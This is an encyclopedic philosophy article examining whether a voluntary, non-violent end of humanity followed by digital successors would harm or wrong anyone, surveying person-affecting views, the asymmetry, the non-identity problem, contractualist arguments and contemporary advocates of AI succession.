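# Person-affecting ethics and the claim that peaceful replacement of humanity harms no one

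## The claim and the terms it depends on

The claim that a peaceful replacement of humanity would harm no one belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will live and who they will be. In the imagined case, people everywhere voluntarily stop having children, everyone already alive lives until they die in the ordinary way, and digital minds (minds that run on computers, whether designed by engineers or copied from brains) inherit the world. The reasoning is that no one dies early, and the children people would otherwise have had never exist, so they lose nothing.

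The claim that replacement would harm no one is different from the claims that it would be permissible or good. The first means that no one who ever lives fares worse because of it. The claim that replacement would be permissible is a moral verdict, and it follows from the first only with a further premise. This is usually the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some person, or that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs some person. A philosopher can accept that replacement would harm no one and still think it impermissible, by holding that some acts are wrong even though they have no victim. The claim that replacement would be good, and something to aim at, is stronger still. Most people who now want artificial intelligence to succeed humanity make this last claim, and they seldom discuss whether replacement would harm anyone.

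### The standard case and its five outcomes

A single example, called the standard case here, is enough to test all of these claims. A last child is born, the roughly 8 billion people then alive live out full lives, and the last of them dies some 120 years later. By stipulation, no one is killed or forced. No government sterilises anyone, no machine takes what people need to live, and no law or threat stands in the way of people who want children. Almost everyone agrees that killing 8 billion people would be monstrously wrong, so a verdict on the standard case does not apply to any violent ending.

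The case is simpler than a real ending would be. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which proposes that humans make way for artificial creatures with better lives, also allows for a gradual decline in which each generation is much smaller than the one before. This would change the timing but little else. A more serious gap is that ruling out killing and force does not guarantee that the last generations live well. If knowing that nobody would come after them made people wretched, replacement would harm them even if it met every condition of the case.

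The case also leaves open what exists once the last human has died. Five outcomes need names:

- Humans continue: births never stop, and the standard case does not happen. The other four outcomes are alternatives to this one.
- Thriving successors: digital minds that have experiences and whose lives go well, possibly much better than human lives.
- Suffering successors: digital minds that have experiences and whose lives are miserable.
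- Unfeeling successors: machines that may build, calculate and converse, and that experience nothing.
- Empty world: no successors of any kind, though other animals may well live on.

For the 8 billion people in the standard case, the last four outcomes can be identical up to their deaths. So anyone who counts only harms to those people, and thinks nothing that happens after a person's death can harm them, must rank a world of thriving successors equal to an empty one. Suffering successors are at least possible victims, because a miserable digital mind exists and its misery is bad for it.

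It may be hard to tell thriving successors from unfeeling ones. The philosopher Émile Torres asks readers to imagine two worlds that look identical. In both, people do experiments, write poetry and sit in bars, but in one of them these people have no inner life. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, reports that many who hope for digital descendants would call the world without inner life worthless. Others ask for more than consciousness. The conditions for successors in *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, include being distinct individuals and having something like art, philosophy and curiosity.

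### Harm, wronging and impersonal value

To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, whether or not they are worse off than before. A dentist who drills a decayed tooth leaves the patient sorer than when they arrived, but does no harm overall, because the patient would otherwise have lost the tooth.

Under this definition, the deaths of 8 billion people in the standard case are not harms that replacement causes, because each person dies when they would have died anyway. As Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people are going to die if humanity does *not* go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. Extinction changes whether others survive them. The definition is harder to apply to a child who is never conceived, because it compares two courses of one life, and that child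 has a life on only one side of the comparison. Much of the dispute about the claim is over what to say in such cases.

To wrong someone is to fail in a duty owed to them, which can happen without harming them. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's letters wrongs her even if she never finds out and her life is unaffected. So showing that replacement leaves no one worse off does not by itself show that it wrongs no one. Someone might have a claim on the present generation that it would violate by having no children, whether or not the violation left that person worse off. Later critics propose that the dead, among others, have such a claim.

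Even if nobody is harmed or wronged, a person may feel that the world has lost something. Suppose the only copy of a tune is in a box that nobody would ever have opened, and the box is thrown away. The tune would have been good for anyone who heard it, which is personal value, or value *for* somebody, but nobody was going to hear it. Those who think its destruction still makes the world slightly worse believe in impersonal value, which is goodness or badness in an outcome that does not consist in its being good or bad for anyone. Others see no loss here, and on a strict person-affecting view they are right.

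Proving that peaceful replacement harms no one would therefore not settle whether it is permissible. Someone who defends it as permissible has to show that it violates no one's claims, and also either rule out impersonal value or deny that such value can make an act wrong.

### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres distinguishes two senses of "extinction". Going Extinct is the process by which a species ends, and Being Extinct is the state of affairs afterwards. Torres models the distinction on the difference between dying and being dead. A person can fear a painful death but be calm about no longer existing, or dread no longer existing even if dying were painless. In the standard case, Going Extinct takes about 120 years, and Being Extinct starts with the last death.

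Nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad to the extent that it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Torres sorts the positions by what they add to this. Equivalence views hold that the badness of human extinction is just the badness of the process of Going Extinct. Further-loss views hold that the state of Being Extinct is also bad, apart from anything that happens to the people who live through the end. Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, though most people who hold them agree that a painful or violent extinction would be terrible.

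Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph that plots the badness of a catastrophe against the number of deaths, up to the point where nobody remains. On all three positions, the line rises with the death toll until the last death. For the equivalence theorist it then goes flat, because there is no one left for anything to happen to. For the further-loss theorist it jumps, perhaps by a huge amount, because all the good that the future might have held is lost. For the pro-extinctionist it starts to fall.

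The standard case involves no early deaths, so if the last generations also live contentedly, the equivalence theorist has nothing to object to. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, accepts this conclusion even if a superintelligent machine persuades everyone, with genuinely good arguments, to have no children. If the persuasion involves no coercion and Going Extinct contains nothing bad, then neither does the extinction. The further-loss theorist still objects. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing wrong in any one person's celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. The pro-extinctionist David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence always harms the person who comes to exist, considers a voluntary end to births the only acceptable way for humanity to go extinct.

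A person-affecting view leads naturally to an equivalence view, because a state with no people in it contains nobody for whom it could be worse. Defenders of peaceful replacement therefore usually hold an equivalence view about the loss of humanity. Further-loss theorists can disagree about replacement, depending on what they think is lost. Mogensen distinguishes those who regret the loss of all the flourishing lives that a long future could hold from those who value humanity itself as an existing thing that people ought to conserve. Both groups would object to an empty world. If thriving successors replace humans, the first group may have no objection, since flourishing lives go on, perhaps in far greater numbers and at a higher level. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them regardless of who has it, this outcome could even be better than one in which humans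 continue. The second group would still object, however well the successors live.

Torres has a second set of terms for this difference. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, whether or not anything takes its place. Final extinction happens when it also leaves no successors. All four endings of the standard case are terminal extinctions, but only the empty world is also a final one. Torres adds normative extinction, in which there are successors but they lack some capacity that they ought to have. Anyone who thinks that value requires consciousness would count unfeeling successors as normative extinction, and as no better than an empty world. Suffering successors fit the scheme less neatly, because the trouble is what happens to them, and they need not lack any capacity that people prize.

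Some writers use "humanity" to include any worthy descendants. A person who uses the word this way can sincerely say that human extinction must never happen while looking forward to the end of *Homo sapiens*. That person is a further-loss theorist about "humanity" and, by Torres's reckoning, a pro-extinctionist about the species. The biological sense avoids this confusion because it defines human extinction as the death of the last *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, grants that this definition is simple but thinks it leaves out much of what people care about.

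### Who defends succession today, and on what ground

In September 2025 a market researcher named Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame further, and create kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot conceive of, he saw no reason to stop it. How many people agree is uncertain. Vox's reporter says the view is not fringe, whereas the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few people hold it but that they are in very influential positions.

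Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and in 2015 he accused Elon Musk of speciesism for disagreeing. Torres collects several more statements like this in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1989 that he cheerfully expected the human race to be in its last century. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, finds grandeur in humanity's small part in a universe moving towards greater complexity. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, wants to pass "the light of consciousness" on to inorganic matter. The movement's own statements conflict, and some of its adherents insist that more technology means more humans.

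Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave four premises: no single authority directs humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. The argument does not show whether succession would be good or permissible, and Sutton grants that some versions of it would be bad. He is optimistic because he thinks designed minds mark one of the great stages in the history of the universe, and that people should be proud of this. He also says that change ought to be voluntary, but this is a wish about how succession should happen, not his reason for welcoming it.

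None of these people argues that succession is acceptable *because* it harms nobody. Faggella, Verdon and Shiller appeal to what the successors would experience. For Shiller, the comfort of the living is only a condition on the plan, and the reason for the plan is that the successors' lives would be better. Page, Moravec, Schmidhuber and Sutton appeal chiefly to the direction in which they think the universe is heading. The philosopher John Danaher gives a different kind of reason for creating artificial offspring, which is that they could make the lives of people now living more meaningful. This reason fits a person-affecting view best because it concerns a benefit to actual people, but it too goes beyond the absence of harm. Critics have a similar impression of successionists' motives. *Why I am not a successionist* complains that many people working on AI safety would choose a successor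 over humanity's own descendants because they think it could be "better".

Several of these are remarks from talks and posts, many of them chosen by opponents, and a longer statement might also claim that replacement is harmless. When harm or wrong does come up, the possible victims are often the machines. Page's charge of speciesism is one example. Another is Sutton's argument, as reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical.

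The claim that peaceful replacement harms no one and the current enthusiasm for AI successors support each other much less than they seem to. If the claim succeeds, it shows only that replacement is permissible, while the enthusiasts want to recommend it. Most of them do so because they think what comes next would have greater value. On a simple person-affecting view, that is no reason to bring it about, since no one would be worse off without it. The enthusiasts' view also covers endings other than the peaceful one assumed in the standard case. Torres notes in Truthdig that most of those who want humanity to die out for the sake of the environment, or because they think life is not worth living, insist that extinction be voluntary, whereas the accelerationist view is compatible with machines taking over by violence.

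## Person-affecting views and which people they count

The modern form of the idea that childless couples deprive nobody comes from a dispute about utilitarianism, the theory that acts are right to the extent that they promote happiness. Critics said the theory obliges people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. The philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) replied in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that they had misread it. He argued that "everyone should be as happy as possible" means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, so a couple who stay childless do not violate it.

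Narveson's answer depends on the utilitarian thesis, as he understood it, that duties come only from the effects of our acts on other people. For any duty, then, we must be able to say for whose sake it exists. Suppose a couple could have a very happy child and decide not to. Nobody around them is less happy than before, and no child exists to be affected. Being born would not have made the child happier either, because a child who is never born has no condition to compare with that life.

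Narveson illustrated the point with an imaginary country, Fervia, whose king announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. He means that a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of the country. The average will go up because he is now counting the Martians too, but no Fervian who hears the news will be any happier. Narveson thought that people make the same mistake when they praise the birth of a happy child for adding to the general happiness.

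The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings. Narveson called this a matter of taste. He argued that duties exist because people do, and that nobody has a duty to create duties, just as the duty to keep promises is no reason to make as many promises as possible. The only case he could think of in which people might have a duty to have children was one where the existing population would suffer without them. He also thought that, on utilitarian grounds, a universe containing people would not be morally better than one containing none. In the standard case, this means that the empty world is no worse than the one in which humans continue.

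The line that made the view famous comes from a 1973 paper by Narveson, quoted in Greaves's *Population axiology*: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Decades later, Narveson described the main point of his 1967 paper in nearly the same words.

### Why people find it plausible

Much of the support for person-affecting views comes from ordinary judgements about families. The philosopher John Broome describes a couple who could have a child with a good life but decide that their own lives will go better without one. Few people would think that the couple act wrongly. Most would also think that the child's prospective good life gave them no reason to have the child, rather than a reason that their own good outweighed.

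The idea that a wrong needs a victim supports the same judgement. When someone breaks a promise or poisons a well, the victim can complain, but when a couple stay childless, the child they might have had does not exist and so cannot complain.

Some philosophers have also hoped that a person-affecting view would let them escape what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the total view's implication that a sufficiently large population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics*, states the person-affecting idea precisely in two clauses. If one outcome is better than another, it is better for at least one individual. And if an outcome is better for someone and worse for no one, it is better.

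Arrhenius suspects that the person-affecting view gets much of its appeal from weaker principles. One is that outcomes differ in value only if they differ in some human good, so a beautiful landscape that benefits nobody adds no value. Another is that all moral goods are features of individual lives. A person can accept both and still hold the total view, because welfare is a human good and belongs to individuals. Neither principle implies that people who never exist do not matter. That conclusion requires the further claim that a person who never exists loses nothing, which needs its own defense.

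Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) did most to turn the person-affecting idea into definite claims, although Parfit was the idea's leading critic. The book separates a narrow from a wide sense in which an outcome can be worse for people. McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981) drew a similar distinction from Parfit's earlier unpublished work. On the narrow reading, an act is worse for people only if someone who exists, now or later, fares worse because of it. On the broad reading, an act is worse for people if a different act would have been better for people, including those whom that act would have created. The narrow reading supports the claim that peaceful replacement harms no one, but the broad reading does not, because it compares different possible people and can count against replacement the good lives that children who are never born could have had.

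### The asymmetry

Suppose a couple know that any child they have would inherit a disease that causes severe, lifelong pain. Narveson thought that they have a duty not to have the child, and most people agree. Yet a couple whose child would be very happy have no duty to have it. McMahan named this pair of judgements the Asymmetry. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends it as the claim that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would predictably not be worth living, but that the prospect of a good life gives no moral reason to create anyone.

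Both judgements are intuitive, but they are hard to explain together. Arrhenius quotes Broome's argument that if it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But had she never lived, there would have been no *her* for it to be worse for. This explains why nobody owes happy children their existence. But Arrhenius points out that the same reasoning would show that nobody can be worse off for existing, however terrible their life, which undermines the other half of the asymmetry.

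Narveson tried to derive both halves from the logic of duties. Under a duty to relieve suffering, if a person is suffering, one should reduce that person's suffering. One complies with this duty if one helps a sufferer or if there is no sufferer to help, and violates it only if someone suffers whom one has failed to help. A couple who have the child with the painful disease violate it, because the child exists and is in pain that they could have prevented. A couple who do not conceive a happy child would not violate even a duty to make everyone as happy as possible.

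McMahan replied that this conflicts with Narveson's claim that being conceived is neither good nor bad for anyone. If the miserable child's existence is not bad for it, its misery must count impersonally, which a person-affecting theory rules out. The remedy is to accept that existence can be good or bad for a person and to require that any wrong have an actual victim. The miserable child is then a victim, but there is no victim when a happy child is never conceived. Jonathan Bennett's *On maximizing happiness* (1978) similarly holds, according to its abstract, that creating someone who will be miserable is wrong because there will be real misery for an actual person.

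Someone can accept the remedy without saying that the child would have been better off unborn. McMahan suggests that a life can be good or bad for the person living it without being better or worse than never existing, so constant agony is bad for whoever suffers it. In the standard case, the asymmetry matters most when the successors suffer. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can think that the children who never come to exist give no reason against replacement, but that the prospect of miserable digital minds gives a strong one.

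### The non-identity problem

A woman has a temporary condition that would cause any child she conceives now to have a handicap. If she waits for it to clear, she will have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But the child she would conceive later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. If she does not wait, the handicapped child, whose life is well worth living, would not have been better off had she waited, because it would not have existed. On the narrow reading, her decision not to wait harms no one and is therefore not wrong.

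McMahan, who uses this case, shows that it extends to whole societies. A large policy changes many people's lives in small ways, and so changes when they conceive. After several generations, probably nobody will be alive who would have existed under a different policy. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now and much better for the trillions who would live two centuries from now and later. Without the policy, later people would have much lower welfare, but none of them would be worse off than they would otherwise have been, because different people would have existed under the policy.

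Philosophers have responded in different ways. Thomas Schwartz accepted the conclusion. He held that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the distant future, because such an obligation would have to be owed to someone. Narveson added a rule that anyone who decides to have a child should have the happiest child they could. McMahan found nothing in Narveson's theory to support the rule, since no one is worse off when a parent ignores it. Parfit thought the problem counted against the narrow view itself.

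The difficulty is serious for anyone who defends peaceful replacement on the ground that it has no victims, because a government that exhausts the soil for the sake of a comfortable century can offer the same defence. The cases differ in that the people who inherit the soil exist, while the children missing from the standard case of replacement never do. A defender can therefore say that no one has a duty to have descendants, but that people who do have them ought to leave them well provided for. This is Narveson's added rule again, and it needs a justification that does not depend on anyone having been made worse off.

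### Four answers to the question of who counts

All narrow views look for someone for whom an act is worse, but their defenders disagree about who is eligible.

Presentists count only people alive when the choice is made. When explaining why neutrality about new people is attractive, Broome (2005) writes that morality cares for "the people there are". Taking that phrase to mean people living today leads to presentism, which Broome does not propose.

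Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever the agent chooses, whether or not they have been born. For example, a child due next month counts when a city is choosing between two pension schemes. Arrhenius discusses a similar view, which he calls strict comparativism, that compares outcomes two at a time and counts only the people who exist in both. When there are only two options, the views agree.

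Actualists count everyone who exists or ever will, and ignore people who could have existed but never do. According to *The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024), W. V. Quine held this view. He wanted to respect the future interests of people now unborn, but only of those who will in fact be born, and he had independent reasons for refusing to recognise possible people who never become actual.

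Other philosophers compare outcomes by the complaints people would have in each. In the simplest version, a person's complaint is the difference between how well they fare and how well they would have fared under the option best for them. A person whose life is not worth living has a complaint even if they would otherwise never have existed. Its size is how far their welfare falls below zero, which is how Melinda Roberts measures such a harm. People who never exist have no complaints. The right choice is the one that leaves the smallest total of complaints among those who exist as a result.

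The table applies these views to three choices, each compared with a world in which humans continue. It assumes that the 8 billion people alive today fare equally well either way, that human lives would otherwise be worth living, and that no successor exists yet. In the last column, today's people adopt a plan under which births stop in about 200 years, and the last generation's lives are then too miserable to be worth living.

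| View | Births end now; successors thrive, feel nothing or never exist | Births end now; successors suffer | Plan adopted now; last generation is wretched in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Necessitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong only if the same people would have been born without the plan |
| Actualism | Permissible if births do end; possibly wrong if they do not | Wrong if it happens; if it does not, the successors' misery does not count | Wrong if it happens |
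| Minimising complaints | Permissible, and on some versions required | Wrong | Wrong |

All four views can therefore permit a peaceful ending. They differ sharply when the successors suffer, and again when the harm is far off.

### How timing changes the verdict

In the standard case, the people who live through the ending are already alive when births stop, so presentists count all of them. But if someone adopts a plan today that takes effect in 200 years, nobody now alive will live to see it. For a presentist, the last generation's comfort or misery is then no reason for or against the plan. Presentists strongly condemn killing people who are alive now, but their view gives them no reason to object to a device set today to kill everyone in 200 years.

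The usual objection to presentism is that it leaves out people who are certain to be born. The 200-year plan also shows that presentism's verdicts can change over time. Once the last generation is alive, a presentist must condemn the plan and try to cancel it, though the only change is that its victims now exist.

Necessitarians can count more people if the plan is secret and leaves earlier conceptions undisturbed, because the same people would then be born before the replacement with or without the plan. If the plan is public, people who know that their line will end in 200 years would marry, move and conceive differently. Within a few generations, nearly everyone born would be someone who would not have existed without the plan, so a necessitarian could count almost none of them.

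Actualists and those who minimise complaints count a wretched last generation whether or not the plan changed who was born. But if its members are only lonely and short of care, their lives may still be worth living. If the plan changed who was born, they would not have existed without it, so they have no complaint against it. This is the non-identity problem. The further off a replacement is, the easier it becomes to say that it harms nobody, but the same would be true of almost any distant plan, good or bad.

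### What critics say against the other three views

Arrhenius tests strict comparativism with a case called Bliss or Hell. Present people choose between a future in which everyone has a hellish life and one in which an equal number of different people have excellent lives. Their own lives are the same either way. Since no future person exists in both outcomes, neither a strict comparativist nor a necessitarian can rank the excellent future above the hellish one.

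Arrhenius (2003) describes an earlier version of the case in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, in which an energy policy slightly benefits present people but leaves future people in misery. A strict comparativist has to favour the policy. By the same reasoning, if the last humans would be slightly more comfortable with successors that suffer than with successors that thrive, a necessitarian should prefer the ones that suffer.

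Comparing outcomes in pairs causes a further problem. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and three groups of people. Group X exists only in A and C and does better in A. Group Y exists only in A and B and does better in B. Group Z exists only in B and C and does better in C. If each comparison counts only the group that exists in both outcomes, B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. A necessitarian who considers all three outcomes at once avoids this circle, but only because no group exists in all three, so nobody counts.

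One repair to person-affecting views is to count miserable lives no matter who lives them, and to ignore happy lives that exist in only one outcome. This gives the right answer in Bliss or Hell. But Arrhenius changes the case so that lives in the worse future are barely worth living instead of hellish, and the repaired view cannot rank the excellent future above that one. If humanity were replaced, the view would imply that it makes no difference whether the successors flourish or have lives barely worth living.

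Actualism faces the problem that whose interests count depends on what people go on to do. Gustafsson discusses Caspar Hare's example in which someone must create either Alice or Bob, each with a life not worth living. If they create Alice, her misery counts and Bob's does not, so they should have created Bob. If they create Bob, they should have created Alice. According to the published summary of *Voices from another world* (2007), Hare objects that an act's moral status can then differ from what it would be if someone performed it. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes a related cycle for those who think that a possible person's interests begin to count once an agent decides to create her. In its example, an imagined woman's interests do not count at first, so creating her is permissible. Once the agent decides to create her, her interests count and may forbid it. If the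 agent then changes their mind, her interests stop counting.

If people in the standard case go on having children, those children will exist, so an actualist must count them. Ending births would then have been wrong, provided the actualist also adds up the welfare that people have in the outcomes where they exist. If people stop having children instead, the children they would have had are not actual, and stopping was permissible. People would therefore need to know whether they will stop before they could use actualism to decide whether to stop.

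Gustafsson adds a problem that does not depend on this shifting alone. An agent first chooses whether to create Bob. Without Bob, Alice has a welfare of 3. With Bob, the agent chooses again, either giving Alice 2 and Bob 5 or giving Alice 4 and Bob 1. Both people would then exist and count, so an agent who adds up welfare would choose the first division, which totals 7 instead of 5. Foreseeing that this would leave Alice with 2, the agent does not create Bob, and Alice has 3. The agent has followed actualism at each step, yet Alice, now the only person who counts, could have had 4 if the agent had created Bob and then favoured her. Gustafsson argues that the problem remains if agents plan around what they could do later instead of what they would do.

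People who minimise complaints avoid Hare's puzzle, because each outcome has a fixed set of complaints whether or not anyone chooses it. They still face the non-identity problem. In a case of Parfit's that Arrhenius discusses, there is money for only one of two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women, curing 1,000 children who will be born anyway. The other would advise women to postpone conception, so that 1,000 healthy children are born instead of 1,000 different children with the same handicap. Parfit thought the programmes equally good, but minimising complaints favours the first. If the second goes ahead, the 1,000 untreated children have a complaint, because they could have been cured. If the first goes ahead, the handicapped children whose conception was not postponed have no complaint, because they would otherwise never have existed. Those who think it matters who would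 have been better off may accept this, though Parfit's verdict has wide support.

The simple version has a worse result when a couple could have twins with excellent lives but could afford a minor operation for only one of them. Whichever twin they treat, the other has a small complaint. If they have no children, nobody has a complaint, so the simple version requires them to remain childless. By the same reasoning, it requires humanity to stop having children, which it had seemed only to permit, because in any long future some people will fare less well than they could have. Its defenders can avoid this only if they allow good lives to offset complaints or restrict which alternatives generate them.

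Nils Holtug drew a similar conclusion from the asymmetry, imagining a last generation that decides whether to have children. Among the billions who would follow, a few would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, while the happiness of the rest would be no reason to create them. Mogensen replies that this argument assumes a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing, which people who accept the asymmetry have independent reason to deny. Someone who simply adds up complaints cannot use this reply, because happy lives add zero to the total and the misery of the few remains in it.

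## The argument that peaceful replacement wrongs nobody

Narrow person-affecting views differ on who counts, but all can permit the standard case.

1. An act is wrong only if it wrongs someone.
2. It is possible to wrong only those who have existed, exist now or will exist.
3. Ending births in the standard case does not wrong anyone now alive.
4. It does not wrong the dead either.
5. The people whose births it prevents never exist.
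6. So peaceful replacement wrongs nobody, and it is permissible.

Premises 2 and 5 cover the children who are never conceived, and premises 3 and 4 cover everyone who is alive or has lived. Premise 1 then implies that if replacement has no victim, it is not wrong. Because the premises are about wronging, they have to rule out broken promises and violated rights as well as losses of welfare.

The list omits the digital minds that might inherit the world, though. If they have experiences, they are among those who "will exist", and none of the premises establishes that their makers do not wrong them. The omission makes no difference if the world is empty or the machines feel nothing. If the successors suffer, the argument fails, because whoever made them has wronged them. A defender has to add the premise that the successors have no complaint about how their makers treated them.

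Premises 1, 3 and 4 all have opponents. Some philosophers think that an act can be wrong without a victim, and others doubt that the last generations would live as well as the standard case supposes. Kaczmarek and Beard (2022), in *Do We Owe the Past a Future*, argue that we can wrong people who made great sacrifices for a future good if we fail to bring it about. But peaceful replacement looks so different from other endings because of the claim about the people who are never born, and the most careful case for that claim comes from contractualism.

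### Finneron-Burns's contractualist version

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is a theory about what people can justify to one another. Under it, whether an act is wrong depends on how the burdens that a principle permitting the act would place on each person compare with the burdens that the alternatives would place on others. If one person's objection to the principle is stronger than anyone's objection to some alternative, that person can reasonably reject the principle, and the act is wrong.

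Scanlon restricts what can count as an objection to a principle, and Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, highlight two of these restrictions. First, impersonal values are not grounds for rejecting a principle, so nobody can object merely that the world would be a poorer place. Second, only the reasons of individuals matter, so many people cannot combine their small complaints into a large one.

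Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks which objections to extinction survive this test. She considers four:

- Extinction would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people to suffer pain or death.
- It would involve various psychological traumas.

She admits only the last two. Against the first, she considers a principle that permits people not to create some person, X. X could object only if the principle burdened X, but if people act on it, X never exists and so bears no burden. Finneron-Burns concludes that we owe justification only to people who did, do or will actually exist. In her view, wronging someone means failing to take their interests into account, and X has no interests.

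She also borrows an argument from the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, who thinks that existence is a requirement for having interests, not an interest itself. Hunger sets back a person's interests because that person already exists, but if a person never comes into existence, there are no interests to set back.

The second reason, the loss of rational life and civilisation, fails because it is impersonal. A living composer might be distressed by the thought that one day nobody will play her music. She has an objection, but it concerns her own distress, so it belongs under the fourth heading.

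According to Finneron-Burns, extinction would not be wrong if a principle permitting it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive, but very few ways of going extinct meet that condition. A nuclear war fails it, and so does a gas that kills everyone painlessly in their sleep, since it takes years of life from them. Compulsory sterilisation fails even if it has no side effects, because people have an interest in deciding for themselves whether to have children. A universal decision to stay childless might fail too, if it left the last generations in despair. To meet the condition, births would have to stop because people want them to, and nobody could suffer for it against their will.

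The condition is sufficient for extinction to be permissible but may not be necessary. Suppose a woman dreads the end of humanity so much that it spoils her old age, and the only thing that would help is for other people to have children they do not want. She can reject a principle that lets them decline only if her objection is stronger than their objection to unwanted pregnancy and parenthood, which seems doubtful. So a contractualist might permit a voluntary extinction that made a few people unhappy. If it made most people unhappy, many of them would presumably want children, and the extinction would be hard to describe as voluntary.

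### Torres's verdict

Torres, an equivalence theorist, reaches the same conclusion about the standard case. But in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) attacks the idea that AI should replace humanity, calling it pro-extinctionism.

This is partly because Torres does not expect a real replacement to resemble the standard case. Torres thinks the most likely ways of Going Extinct are violent and involuntary, and quotes Lanier's report that he often meets people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. In Torres's account, the project ends with *Homo sapiens* losing power, being marginalized and finally disappearing. These objections concern what would happen to living people, so an equivalence theorist can consistently make them.

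Another objection concerns mind-uploading, the proposal to copy a brain's structure onto a computer. Torres argues that an upload would not be the person whose brain it copied, because software can exist in two copies and a self cannot. If there were two copies of you and one died, you would be both alive and dead. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci concludes that pressing the upload button would be a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If they are right, someone who agrees to a digital future because they believe they will live on in it is mistaken about what they are agreeing to. This matters for premise 3, because anyone who encouraged the mistake may have wronged that person even without using force.

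None of this applies to a replacement that really is voluntary and honest. Torres has some sympathy for a further-loss view, which Torres calls humanism, and someone who holds it could object to the standard case as well. The equivalence view alone gives no reason to object to that case or to pursue replacement. So a person can consistently think that people may let humanity end and that those who campaign for its end have no good case.

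### Whether never existing can be worse for someone

Premise 5 is true by stipulation, but it helps the argument only if never existing cannot be a misfortune for the person who never exists. Some philosophers think it can. They propose that never existing has the same value for a person as a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. Beard and Kaczmarek trace this idea to work by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve and by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz.

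Suppose that one of the prevented children, Rosa, would have had a life with a welfare of 70. If never existing counts as zero, preventing her birth makes her worse off by 70. That is as bad as reducing a living person's welfare from 70 to zero, which would be a terrible thing to do to anyone. If ending births does this to every child who would otherwise have been born, the standard case has more victims than any war.

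The obvious objection is Broome's, that if Rosa had never existed, there would have been no Rosa for it to be worse for. A defender of the comparison can reply that it holds only in worlds that contain Rosa. If she is alive, she can truthfully say that existing is better for her than never having existed, but it does not follow that anything is worse for anyone in a world without her. This reply answers Broome and explains why Rosa might be grateful to her parents. But the comparison no longer supports the critic of replacement, because in the standard case Rosa never exists, and so nobody is worse off.

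The bolder claim, that the loss is real even though Rosa never exists, creates a different problem for contractualists. Almost any decision affects who is born, even a change to a town's bus timetable. Everyone who might have been born under the old timetable has then suffered a loss as grave as Rosa's and can reject the new one, while those who would be born only under the new timetable can reject the old one. Few if any principles are safe from rejection, and even everyday activities would be wrong, as Finneron-Burns put it in an earlier paper. Beard and Kaczmarek agree that this is a serious problem. It also makes the bolder claim a weak objection to replacement in particular, since people who went on having children would still be depriving all the other children they might have had instead.

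The trouble comes from judging principles by individual objections. A consequentialist who adds up welfare can accept the bold claim, rank the timetables by their totals, and object to the empty world because its total is low. But that objection follows from the total view and does not depend on any claim that Rosa is a victim.

### Claims of possible people

Rahul Kumar has suggested a way to count possible people without saying that they suffer a loss. A negligent or vicious person wrongs a victim who escapes harm by luck. If wronging someone does not require burdening them, perhaps Rosa's lack of a burden does not rule out wronging her. Finneron-Burns accepts the point about luck but thinks it does not extend to Rosa. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still ignored the interests that go with standpoints actual people could have occupied, such as that of a pedestrian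 on the road. She argues that being brought into existence is not an interest that goes with any standpoint.

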